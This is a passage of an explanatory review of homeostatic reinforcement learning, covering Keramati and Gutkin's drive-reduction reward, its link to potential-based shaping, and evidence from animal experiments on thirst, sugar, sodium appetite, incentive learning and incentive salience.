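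Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus, and riding away loses it again. Over an endless path, the potentials cancel as the drives did in the proof, and the bonuses sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

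To apply this to drive reduction, let the potential be minus the drive, so that it is highest at the setpoint. The shaping term is then $D(s)-\gamma D(s')$, and we can split the drive-reduction reward into two parts:

$$D(s)-D(s')=\left[D(s)-\gamma D(s')\right]-(1-\gamma)D(s')$$

The part in brackets is pure shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest is a penalty on each step of $1-\gamma$ times the new drive. When $\gamma$ is below 1, $1-\gamma$ is a positive constant, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies either. Drive reduction therefore ranks policies exactly as a reward of minus the drive would. When $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty is zero and the whole reward is shaping, so it gives the agent no basis for preferring one policy to another.

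*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general method for turning a broad class of problems, in which the objective can depend on the whole distribution of an agent's returns, into ordinary reinforcement learning. When applied to homeostasis, the method produces exactly the reward that Keramati and Gutkin designed.

Two rewards that favour the same policy can still differ in how easily an agent learns from them. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based shaping to a learner's reward has the same effect on its updates as adding the potential to its initial estimates. So an agent that learns from drive reduction, with all its estimates starting at zero, learns like an agent that receives the per-step penalty and initially estimates each state's value as minus its drive.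 A state would have that value if the drive stayed at its present level forever, so the estimate is a reasonable first guess and much better than starting from zero.

This may be why drive reduction works well in practice. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies in agents learning continuous motor control, and found that rewards based on differences in drive performed best. But someone who saw only a fully trained agent's behaviour couldn't tell whether its reward had been based on reductions in drive or on the level of drive, which makes it harder to say what, if anything, the agent wants.

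### Acting before the need arises

The theorem concerns the total drive over time, so it allows an agent to raise its drive now if this prevents a bigger rise later. Keramati and Gutkin use this to answer the objection that animals act without a deficit. Their main example is Mansfield and Cunningham's 1980 experiment, in which rats encountered a distinctive cue every day and then got an injection of ethanol. Mansfield and Cunningham measured the rats' body temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after the injection. It fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats encountered the cue but got no ethanol, and their temperature rose significantly above normal.

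The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. After four days of the cue without ethanol, this response had weakened, and when the injections resumed, the rats' temperature again fell further.

A small example with invented numbers shows why leaving the setpoint in advance can be worthwhile. Suppose ethanol lowers the rat's temperature by 3 units and the drive is the distance from the setpoint. If the rat does nothing, its drive goes 0, 0, 3, 0. If it starts to warm itself at the cue, it is 1 unit too warm before the ethanol acts and only 1 unit too cold afterwards, so its drive goes 0, 1, 1, 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward is −0.27 for doing nothing and −0.19 for warming up. The rat should therefore warm up, even though the first reward for doing so is negative. In this example, anticipation is better only if $\gamma$ is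 between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the later cold counts too little to be worth preparing for, and at 1 both options give a total reward of 0.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated the experiment with an agent that could either start the warming response at the cue or do nothing. The ethanol came an hour later in either case, and the reward for each choice was the discounted sum of changes in drive over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 simulated agents, the agents chose the warming response more often as training went on, and their temperature fell less, as it did in the rats. When the ethanol stopped, the same response pushed the temperature above the setpoint. The simulation explains why an animal would come to use such a response, but not where the response comes from, because the agent was given it as one of two options.

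Another experiment suggests that rats can't use every cue in this way. In *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, Cunningham and Hallett gave rats one flavour before ethanol and another before salt water, 16 times each. The rats became tolerant to the ethanol and learned to dislike the flavour that came before it, so they had learned what the flavour predicted. Yet the flavour didn't affect how much tolerance they showed. The simulated agent could use a flavour that reliably predicts ethanol as well as any other cue, but a rat may be unable to learn the policy that is best for it according to the theorem.

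Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn arbitrary actions in anticipation, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. They contrast this with allostasis, or predictive regulation, which they take to involve only reflexive anticipatory responses. Yoshida and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fever. An infection disturbs the body's immune signals, and a higher temperature helps restore them. Fever moves body temperature further from its normal level for a while, but reduces the body's total deviation over time.

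### An equivalence by definition

A referee of the revised paper objected that Keramati and Gutkin had assumed what they claimed to prove, because the way they define drive and reward makes it unsurprising that seeking the reward leads to the setpoint. The referee added that the proof holds only within the theory, and Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract. Another referee, who wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle, had already found it "a little self-evident" that one can apply optimal control to homeostasis.

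The objection is correct, and the link to shaping strengthens it, since the theorem is a special case of a result that holds for any potential. The theorem can't show that real animals seek drive reduction, or that what they seek keeps them healthy. But a definition can have unexpected consequences. The people who rewarded the bicycle program for approaching its goal didn't expect it to ride in circles. The theorem guarantees that an agent can't exploit the drive-reduction reward in this way, because any trip away from the setpoint and back loses more reward than it gains. If the battery robot learned from drive reduction, it would gain nothing by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery.

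### Paths that allow no return

A more serious objection is that some paths are impossible. The argument for discounting compares the direct path with detours that come back, such as raising body temperature from 37°C to 45°C and lowering it again. A referee pointed out that an animal that reaches 45°C can never return. If so, it never gets the reward for cooling down, and the detour is a bad choice even without discounting.

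This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because an undiscounted agent would still be indifferent to a detour it could survive, such as letting its temperature rise to 39°C and fall again. The objection also raises a problem about learning. Reinforcement learners discover that an action is bad by trying it, so an animal can't learn this way to avoid an action that would kill it.

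Keramati and Gutkin replied with a new set of simulations. The setpoint is 0, and the agent starts at 30 and can move up or down by one unit on each trial. It knows nothing at first, so it moves at random. The chance of ten moves in a row away from the setpoint is about one in a thousand, so the agent will probably turn back before it has gone far. When it returns to a state where it previously moved away from the setpoint, it is less likely to make that move again because it has learned from the punishment. One agent ran for a million trials and never went beyond 40. In another simulation, 100,000 agents ran for 1,500 trials each, and their average state converged on the setpoint. The largest deviation any of them reached was 61.

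Whether a deviation of 61 units is safe depends on what a unit means. If one unit is 0.1°C, the agents start at 40°C and the worst of them reaches 43.1°C, which is below the fatal 45°C. If one unit is 0.2°C, they start at 43°C and the worst reaches 49.2°C, which is above it. Nothing in the simulation is fatal, so it shows that the agents rarely wander far, not that they avoid a fatal limit. No action changes an agent's state by more than one unit, as eating something poisonous might, and the state doesn't drift when the agent does nothing. An animal that runs short of water in a desert may be unable to restore its water level.

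The simulations also fit poorly with the claim that discounting is necessary. Keramati and Gutkin tested values of 0 and 1, and report that the agents avoided extreme states whatever the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 1, the reward is purely shaping. By Wiewiora's result, such an agent learns as if it received no reward but initially estimated each state's value as the negative of the drive in that state. It therefore stays near the setpoint because of this implicit starting estimate, not because of the long-run total that the theorem is about.

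Death also breaks the equivalence between rewarding drive reduction and giving a reward of minus the drive. Suppose an agent with a drive of 8 can either stay at that level forever or die at once. If its reward on every step is minus its drive, it does better by dying, because death ends the negative rewards. If it is rewarded for drive reduction, neither option brings any further reward, and any chance of recovery makes staying alive better. A designer could add a large penalty for death so that the first agent prefers to live, but then the reward would no longer come from the drive alone.

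### Drive and surprise

Keramati and Gutkin also connect their drive to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory, according to which organisms act to minimise surprise. Surprise here is a technical term for the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state, so rare states have high surprise. Evolution has confined each species to a limited range of internal states, and a fish out of water, for example, is in a state that has very high surprise.

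Keramati and Gutkin propose that the probability of an internal state $H$ falls exponentially with its drive:

$$p(H)\propto e^{-D(H)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that surprise equals drive plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one surprise value from another, so the reward is the same whether we compute it from the fall in drive or the fall in surprise.

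This identity is a stipulation, because almost any drive function can be turned into a probability distribution this way. It could become an empirical claim if somebody measured how often animals are in each state and compared this with how hard they work to leave it. If the identity holds, a state with a drive of 4 should be about 55 times less likely than the setpoint. Doubling every drive would leave the agent's best policy unchanged but raise the 55 to nearly 3,000. The identity therefore requires a definite scale for the drive, which the best policy doesn't determine.

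Keramati and Gutkin say that homeostatic reinforcement learning and the free-energy theory are similar in spirit, but that the free-energy theory describes what the brain computes while theirs describes the algorithm it uses. The free-energy theory also relies on approximate Bayesian inference, so the approximations limit an organism's rationality, whereas homeostatic reinforcement learning relies on optimal control and is limited by its learning algorithm.

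The difference they consider most relevant to learning is that the free-energy theory doesn't need reward, whereas an agent in their model can achieve homeostasis only by computing reward. This is true of the model as they built it, but their theorem suggests an alternative. Laurencon and colleagues used the theorem's equivalence to replace the reward with the drive in their learning rule. Their simulated agent estimated its total future drive directly and chose actions to reduce it. It started with no knowledge of its surroundings or of how its body would react, and had to find several resources at fixed places while managing its fatigue. After training, when it was short of a resource, it estimated a lower future drive for places near that resource.

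## Reward that comes before the need is met

Digestion is slow, so by the time a pellet raises a rat's glucose, the rat has usually done many things since pressing the lever. If reward came only when the drive fell, the rat would have trouble learning which action had produced it. Keramati and Gutkin point out that dopamine neurons fire in a burst as soon as an animal gets unexpected food. But the reward equation includes the drive after the outcome, which is still in the future at the first bite.

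### Estimating the effect from taste

Keramati and Gutkin's answer is that taste and smell give the animal an estimate of what the food will do. Write $K_t$ for the true effect of an outcome on the internal state and $\hat K_t$ for the effect that the animal expects from sensing it. The reward depends on the estimate:

$$r(H_t,\hat K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+\hat K_t)$$

The internal state still changes by the true effect, so $H_{t+1}=H_t+K_t$. The animal can compute this reward as soon as it tastes the food, because the reward depends only on the animal's present internal state and the estimate. The estimate could be innate or learned from earlier meals.

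Information about hunger and taste could both plausibly reach the dopamine system. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. Taste may act partly through the brain's own opioids. Drugs that block opioid receptors make tasty food less pleasant and lower an animal's breakpoint, the most work it will do to get the food. Drugs that stimulate the receptors raise the breakpoint. This is evidence that hunger and taste both affect the value of food, but not that the brain subtracts one drive from another. A referee objected that the background level of dopamine rises and stays up during a meal, although each bite should be worth less than the last. Keramati and Gutkin replied that their model covers only brief bursts of dopamine.

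If the estimate is accurate, the reward is the same as before. One unit of food at a deficit of 10 still earns 2.82. Suppose an animal with that deficit drinks saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, and the taste leads it to expect one unit of food. The first sip also earns 2.82 but leaves the deficit at 10, so the second sip earns 2.82 as well. In Keramati and Gutkin's explanation, animals seek saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their drive.

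The explanation is plausible for a few sips, but over a longer period it implies that saccharin is more rewarding than food. If $\gamma=0.9$ and there is no decay, an agent that eats one unit per step until its deficit is gone earns a total discounted reward of about 15.0, while an agent that sips saccharin forever earns about 28.2 and stays hungry. The theorem about reward and stability doesn't rule this out, because its proof needs the drive after one step to cancel against the drive before the next. They don't cancel when the animal computes the drive after a step from a wrong estimate. Keramati and Gutkin accept that the theorem holds only if the estimate is unbiased. An animal could stop preferring saccharin by correcting its estimate, which they allow for but leave out of their simulations.

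### Water by mouth and by stomach tube

Drinking rewards the behaviour that led to it, and it also makes the animal stop drinking. In the model, the reward depends on the water's estimated effect and the stopping depends on its true effect, so an experimenter should be able to separate the two by getting water into an animal without letting it taste any.

In 1969, McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water by mouth. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water by mouth to one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach to the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then pecked less. The birds with the tube never took up pecking it, although the water would have relieved their thirst. McFarland also gave birds different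 proportions of their water by the two routes, and found that the point at which they stopped depended only on the total amount.

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of the experiment, the agent learns what to expect from each key and computes the reward from that expectation and its current thirst. As it learns that the yellow key brings water, it pecks more. As its internal state nears the setpoint, the expected water is worth less, so the agent pecks less. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a fixed reward would reproduce only the rise, and a classical feedback model only the fall. The agent with the tube soon stops pecking both keys and remains thirsty.

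The simulation reproduces the rise and fall well, but the result for the tube is less impressive. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent estimates the effect of unsensed water as zero, so it can't learn to value that water. They don't explain why an animal that repeatedly pecks a key and becomes less thirsty wouldn't notice the connection.

They also simulated an agent that gets half a unit of water by mouth and half by tube on each peck. It takes in the same total as an agent that gets the whole unit by mouth, but more slowly, because it expects only half a unit. They therefore predict that animals will reach satiety sooner when a larger share of their water comes by mouth.

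The evidence on food is less clear-cut. Keramati and Gutkin use the same assumption to answer the objection to Hull about food infused into a vein. They add that food delivered by tube to the stomach is also unrewarding "in some cases", citing Miller and Kessen's 1952 comparison of the reward effects of food by stomach tube and by mouth. If it is unrewarding only in some cases, the estimate for untasted food can't always be zero.

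### Stopping before the water arrives

The model accounts for the delay in digestion when computing reward, but not in how the agent becomes sated. In the simulation, each drink changes the internal state immediately. If the water took longer to arrive, the agent would drink far too much. Suppose it has a water deficit of 10 units and drinks one unit at a time, but none of the water reaches its blood until it has drunk 20 units. Its internal state stays at a deficit of 10 until then, so the agent values every sip as much as the first and ends up at least 10 units above its setpoint.

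Real animals stop drinking before they have restored their water balance. In an experiment by Hoffmann and others, described in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023), dehydrated rats drank almost continuously for 5 to 8 minutes and then stopped. Stretching of the stomach seems to be one early signal to stop, and the throat may provide another by registering how much the animal has swallowed.

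Taste can also contribute to satiation. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) describes recordings from PRLH neurons, which are brainstem neurons named after a hormone they produce, in mice. When a mouse drank glucose, these neurons became active in time with its licks. They responded almost as strongly when it drank the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, but sucralose infused into the stomach had no such effect. In mice with a greatly reduced ability to taste, the response to drinking glucose fell from 3.8 to 0.6 standardised units, although the gut hormone CCK still activated the neurons normally.

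This is hard to reconcile with Keramati and Gutkin's claim that satiation is independent of taste. McFarland's finding that only the total matters may hold for water in birds but not for sugar in mice. Or signals from the mouth may slow an animal's intake during a meal without changing the total it consumes. In either case, digestion is slow, so an animal regulating its intake has to allow for what it has already swallowed. In the model's terms, it would have to estimate its current need as well as the effect of the next mouthful.

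### Sugar without sweetness

Food can be rewarding even when an animal can't taste it, so reward doesn't depend only on an estimate from taste. *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) describes mice that lacked the gene *trpm5*, which is needed to taste sweetness. These mice still came to prefer sucrose solution because of its calories. Sucrose also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, as tasty food normally does. According to Scientific American, in a control test with sucralose, normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the mice without *trpm5* did not.

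The sweet-blind mice might still taste sugar a little. Sclafani, Zukerman and Ackroff (2020) tested for this in mice without *trpm5* and in mice without part of the sweet receptor. In one-minute tests, before digestion could have much effect, neither kind of mouse showed much attraction to glucose or fructose, which suggests that a sweet taste isn't what attracts these mice. In one-hour tests, about half of the mice without the receptor part preferred glucose to fructose, by 78 to 84 percent, while normal mice had a weak preference or none. An hour is long enough for either digestion or some remaining sense of glucose to play a part.

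*Taste-independent detection of the caloric content of sugar in Drosophila* (Dus, Min and colleagues, 2011) reports similar results in fruit flies. Flies without two of their sugar receptors couldn't taste sugar, but after 15 hours of starvation they still ate it in preference to plain agar.

Researchers have begun to trace how this information reaches the brain. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013) reports an experiment on mice that could not taste sweetness. The mice received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups later chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 percent of the time, but mice without these hypothalamic neurons chose it only 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance. Their difference from one control group just reached significance at the usual 5 percent level,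 and their difference from the other did not.

Other work points to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) reviews two accounts of the route. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the effect of sucrose after swallowing depends largely on the left branch of the nerve and on dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum, and activating this pathway can keep animals working hard. Han and colleagues instead found a route through the right branch to the dorsal striatum.

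One result comes closer to Hull's original idea. *Glucose utilization rates regulate intake levels of artificial sweeteners* reports that interfering with the body's ability to burn glucose suppressed dopamine release in the dorsal striatum while mice consumed sugar. If the brain responds to the burning of glucose, and not just to its arrival, the signal is much closer to a real reduction of need than a sweet taste is.

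Keramati and Gutkin could accommodate these findings by letting the gut contribute to the estimate. They would have to drop the assumption that food delivered by tube has an estimated effect of zero, but they could keep the drive equation. The estimate would still be fallible, because signals from the gut can also be wrong. Glucose and fructose provide about the same energy, yet in 24-hour tests the sweet-blind mice came to prefer glucose but not fructose. Dayan calls this a prominent anomaly, since an animal should benefit from eating fructose, which the liver readily turns into fat.

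### A model of sodium appetite and dopamine

Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them avidly after a diuretic drains their sodium. This makes salt a convenient test of the model, because an experimenter can change the need without changing the taste. Salt on the tongue triggers dopamine release only in rats that are short of sodium.

Duriez and colleagues modelled this with an agent that regulates only its sodium level and can correct its taste-based estimate. After each drink, the estimate moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the true effect:

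$$\hat K\leftarrow\hat K+\epsilon\,(K-\hat K)$$

It starts above zero, because even the first taste of salt releases dopamine in a depleted rat. Every 15 seconds, the agent chooses to drink one of two solutions or neither. Its prediction error is the reward computed from the taste, minus both the value it expected from that choice and a fixed penalty for the effort of drinking. Duriez and colleagues treat this error as the model's equivalent of a burst of dopamine.

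In a ten-minute test by Fortin and Roitman in 2018, sodium-depleted rats had one bottle of sodium chloride and another of either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. When the second bottle held potassium, it made up about a tenth of what they drank, but they drank lithium about as readily as sodium. Lithium chloride activates the same taste fibres as sodium chloride but does nothing for a sodium deficit. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until the agents drank the same proportion of potassium as the rats. The agents then also drank lithium and sodium about equally, though the model had not been fitted to the lithium data. This was almost inevitable, because the agents had a single estimate for the two tastes.

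The agents' estimate of what the taste signalled approached the true effect of sodium when the alternative was potassium. When the alternative was lithium, the estimate settled at about half the true effect, because sodium kept raising it and lithium kept lowering it towards zero. In longer simulations, the agents offered lithium took longer to reach the setpoint and drank more in total. Duriez and colleagues also predict that a depleted rat with only lithium to drink will learn that the taste is useless and stop drinking. In the simulation, this happened within 25 minutes. Testing the prediction in real rats would need care, because lithium chloride also makes them ill and they might stop for that reason.

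The dopamine data come partly from a 2016 experiment by Cone and others, who gave five sodium-depleted rats ten infusions of sodium chloride into the mouth. The rats released more dopamine during the first five infusions than during the last five, and the simulated agents' prediction errors declined similarly. Fortin and Roitman's recordings showed strong dopamine responses to sodium and lithium and none to potassium, and the model reproduced this pattern. In both comparisons, the simulated and measured responses didn't differ significantly.

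However, with only five or six rats, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a good fit. Duriez and colleagues also rescaled the results so that one response in each comparison equalled 1 for both rats and agents. The comparisons therefore test only the relative sizes of the responses.

The decline over the ten infusions may have little to do with need. In the simulation, the sodium level starts at 2 and rises by about 0.38 with each infusion. If the setpoint is 212, as Duriez and colleagues give for their simulations of the bottle test, ten infusions remove less than 2 percent of the deficit. With $m=3$ and $n=4$, this would lower the reward by less than 1 percent. Almost all of the simulated decline would come from the agent's growing expectation of the reward, and an ordinary learner with a fixed reward would show that decline too.

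The stronger evidence for the model is that rats with enough sodium show no dopamine response to salt, which a fixed reward can't explain. But the match is only approximate. At the setpoint the model produces a negative prediction error, because more salt would raise the drive. Duriez and colleagues treat this as no dopamine release, assuming the background level is too low to show a dip. If it were higher, the model would predict a visible fall.

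They also acknowledge that the agents drink fixed volumes at regular intervals, and that nobody knows whether or how neurons encode the drive. The model simplifies the delay that made an estimate necessary. The agent learns the true effect of each drink before its next choice, whereas a real animal would find out much later and have to work out which drink was responsible.

### "Liking" as an early draft

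Dayan's essay addresses this delay, starting from a distinction that Berridge and his colleagues draw between "liking", the pleasure value of a food, and "wanting", its power to motivate the animal to get it. Researchers usually measure "liking" in animals by their face and mouth movements. Opioid drugs change these movements but dopamine drugs largely don't, while "wanting" depends heavily on dopamine. Dayan proposes that "liking" is a quick first estimate of a food's long-run worth, which slower signals from digestion later correct.

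The estimate enters learning as a potential, as in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the prediction error becomes

$$\delta=r+\left[\phi(s')-\phi(s)\right]+V(s')-V(s)$$

where $\phi$ is the value suggested by the taste. Suppose a piece of food will be worth 1 when the gut has digested it. Ideally, $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1 when the animal tastes the food, stays there while the food is in the gut, and falls back to 0 when digestion is complete. The taste contributes +1 to the error straight away. Later the true reward of 1 arrives just as $\phi$ falls by 1, and the two cancel, so the animal doesn't count the food twice. With saccharin, the taste also contributes +1, but no reward arrives to offset the later fall of 1, and the total is zero. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that digestion has to pay back.

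In Keramati and Gutkin's equation, the estimate replaces the true reward, and an agent with a fixed estimate can collect a reward of 2.82 from every sip of saccharin. In Dayan's version, the reward from each sip is followed by an equal loss, so the agent gains nothing in the long run even if the taste never becomes less pleasant.

Dayan simulated three flavours to show the effect on learning. One had a nutritional value of 2 but no sweetness, one had a sweetness of 2 but no nutritional value, and one had 1 of each. The nutritious flavour gained value slowly and ended up highest. The sweet one gained value quickly and then fell back to zero. The mixed flavour reached its proper value quickly, because its sweetness matched its nutritional value. Dayan knows of no experiment that has compared flavours in exactly this way.

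Some existing results fit this pattern. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone makes animals prefer a food and eat more of it. But taste is much less reinforcing without nutrition and, unlike sucrose, doesn't lead animals to respond more for the food. In the experiments on glucose burning, hungry mice shifted from sweetener to glucose once they had tried glucose while hungry. According to Dayan, Tellez and colleagues found that sucrose and sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum but different amounts in the dorsal striatum. This would be expected if the ventral striatum received the early estimate, though evidence that signals from the gut also reach it makes this less clear.

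It is hard for an animal to check the value suggested by a taste against the food's later effect, because that value has to last until digestion is complete and the animal has to match each result to the right food. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to match the results to the right pellets. When Dayan simulated a taste signal that fades too soon, the agent's estimate rose quickly, dipped for a couple of hundred trials, and then recovered.

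Learning also changes "liking" less than one might expect. A food eaten before an illness can become disgusting, even if it didn't cause the illness. But when animals learn that a new flavour is nourishing, the change is mostly in how much they "want" it rather than how much they "like" it. A sweet taste can therefore still produce a favourable first estimate after the animal has learned that the food has no nutritional value.

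A sodium-depleted rat gets a burst of dopamine when it first tastes lithium chloride, even though lithium chloride won't raise its sodium level. In Duriez and colleagues' model, the reward at that moment comes from the sodium that the rat wrongly expects because of the taste.

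## Where animal appetite and the model part

A rat that is drinking already has the taste in its mouth, but a rat deciding whether to press a lever has to value food that it can't yet taste. If the rat has become hungrier since it learned to press, the drive equation makes the food worth more. Researchers have found opposite answers, in two kinds of experiment, to whether the rat presses more straight away. In one, a change of need makes no difference until the rat has consumed the food in its new state, while in the other it makes a difference at once.

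### Incentive learning

In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The solution relieves thirst and the pellets don't, but according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022), the rats favoured the action that had earned the solution only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

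Balleine found the same for hunger in 1992. According to *Animal emotion* (2018), he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, both new to them. When he then deprived some rats of food, they pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten one of the foods while hungry did adjust their pressing to its higher value.

The effect also works in the other direction, so rats that learned to press while hungry don't immediately slow down when they are full. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found that reducing rats' thirst after training made them press less only if they had already had the drink in the less thirsty state. The rats got nothing for pressing during the test, so they couldn't learn the drink's new value then.

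Psychologists call this incentive learning, which means learning what an outcome is worth in a given state of need by consuming it in that state. A rat that has never eaten a particular pellet while hungry apparently doesn't know that hunger makes the pellet better.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used levers as signals. When a lever came out of one wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of sugar solution in its mouth. When a lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A third lever signalled nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

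On a later day, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a sodium shortage, which these rats had never experienced. They then presented the levers again without any squirts. The rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014) report in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this behaviour was more than ten times as frequent as during training, and that the salt lever was nearly as attractive as the sugar lever. The rats treated the other two levers as before.

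The change came the first few times the salt lever appeared, before the rats had tasted salt in their new state. They had only ever found this salt unpleasant.

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, the sodium shortage alone did not raise Fos significantly, but the shortage and the lever together did. In parts of the nucleus accumbens, the shortage alone caused at most a third of the rise that the two caused together, so the need alone was not enough to explain the response.

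### What different learners would do

The homeostatic model's predictions for these experiments depend on how the agent stores values. A model-free agent stores one number for each action or cue, built up from past rewards, and keeps no record of which outcome produced it. A model-based agent learns which outcome to expect and calculates that outcome's value when it has to choose. Keramati and Gutkin's general description has a model-free learner, but the agent in their simulation of thirsty birds is model-based.

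Suppose that $m=3$ and $n=4$ in the drive equation and that the salt lever predicts one unit of sodium. That unit gives a reward of −1 to a rat at its setpoint, but would give 2.82 to a rat with a sodium deficit of 10. A model-free agent trained at the setpoint has stored a negative value for the lever and would still avoid it when deficient, whereas a model-based agent would compute 2.82 and approach.

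If the model-free agent stores a separate value for each internal state, as Keramati and Gutkin propose, it has no stored value for the lever during a sodium deficit. It would start from zero and ignore the lever, or avoid the lever if it generalised from similar states.

The table compares four kinds of agent with the rats. The middle two columns are about a lever that earns food. The agent eats the food in its new state without pressing the lever, as the rats in the incentive learning experiments did.

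| How the agent values a lever | Right after the need changes | After eating the food in the new state | Salt lever during the first sodium deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored value, whatever the need | No change | No change | Avoids it |
| A separate stored value for each level of need | Starts from zero | Still zero | Ignores it |
| Predicts the outcome and computes its value from current need | Changes at once | No further change | Approaches it |
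| Predicts the outcome and recalls how good it was | No change | Changes | Avoids it |
| **Rats** | **No change** | **Changes** | **Approach it** |

No single agent matches the rats on all three. Model-free learning explains one part of incentive learning, which is that pressing doesn't change straight away. But it can't explain why eating the pellets somewhere else changes how much the rat presses. Temporal-difference learning passes value back only along a sequence the animal has experienced, and in the new state the rat has never pressed the lever and then eaten. The rat must know that the lever brings pellets and separately remember how good pellets are.

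The result from the thirsty birds is inconclusive because they drank throughout the test and could have learned what water was worth as their thirst fell. Experiments on incentive learning withhold the food during the test to prevent this.

The best defense of the model is that a rat may use more than one method. Dayan and Berridge suggest that responses to a cue can depend directly on current need, while deliberate actions may depend on a memory of how good the outcome was when the animal last had it. Nibbling the salt lever had never earned the rats anything, so it was a response to a cue and not an action aimed at getting salt. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, also argue that needs control actions through two processes, one of them through cues associated with the outcome.

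This reply doesn't change the drive equation, because the equation gives the reward for consuming something and doesn't specify how an animal remembers that reward. A rat that eats a pellet while hungry gets the larger reward and stores it. But Keramati and Gutkin would have to give up the idea that a change in need automatically changes the value of every action the animal has learned.

The division between cues and actions has exceptions, though. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) cites evidence that rats also work harder for salt the first time they are short of sodium, before they could have learned its new value. Thirsty rats that become hungry can also favour an action that earned sugar before tasting the sugar again, though going from hunger to thirst has no such direct effect. Cues in the cage might explain the salt result, but each thirsty rat worked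 for both outcomes in the same cage, so the cues should have affected both actions equally.

The drive equation has an advantage in the Dead Sea experiment. Dayan and Berridge point out that a model-based learner with only unpleasant memories of salt has no pleasant value to retrieve. The equation can compute one for a state the animal has never been in, as long as the animal can tell that the taste means sodium. A rat that has never been short of sodium can't have learned that salt relieves a shortage, so this part of the estimate is presumably innate.

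### Incentive salience

Berridge explains the Dead Sea result using incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue has on an animal. He calls this "wanting", in contrast to "liking", and uses the quotation marks to distinguish it from desires that involve thinking about a goal. He traces the idea to Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's own power to attract. In the 1980s, Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current bodily state, just as food tastes better to a hungry person. A cue for food therefore attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one, even if both have learned the same thing about it.

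Zhang and colleagues turned this into equations in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). As Keramati and Gutkin present the model, the animal learns the value of a cue $s$ as if it were in a fixed reference state, and then multiplies it by a factor $\psi_t$ that depends on its current state:

$$r(s,\psi_t)=\psi_t\,r(s,\psi=1)$$

A change in need changes $\psi_t$ immediately, so the cue's pull changes without new learning.

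Keramati and Gutkin object that an account based on $\psi_t$ can't explain why rats warm themselves before an expected injection of ethanol. When the cue appears, the rat's temperature is still normal, so $\psi_t$ gives it no reason to warm up.

The point about anticipation is fair, but it is only weak evidence against incentive salience as an account of how cues attract animals. The drive equation alone has the same difficulty, since warming up from a normal temperature brings an immediate negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin's agent learns to warm up only because they add up the changes in drive over the following 24 hours.

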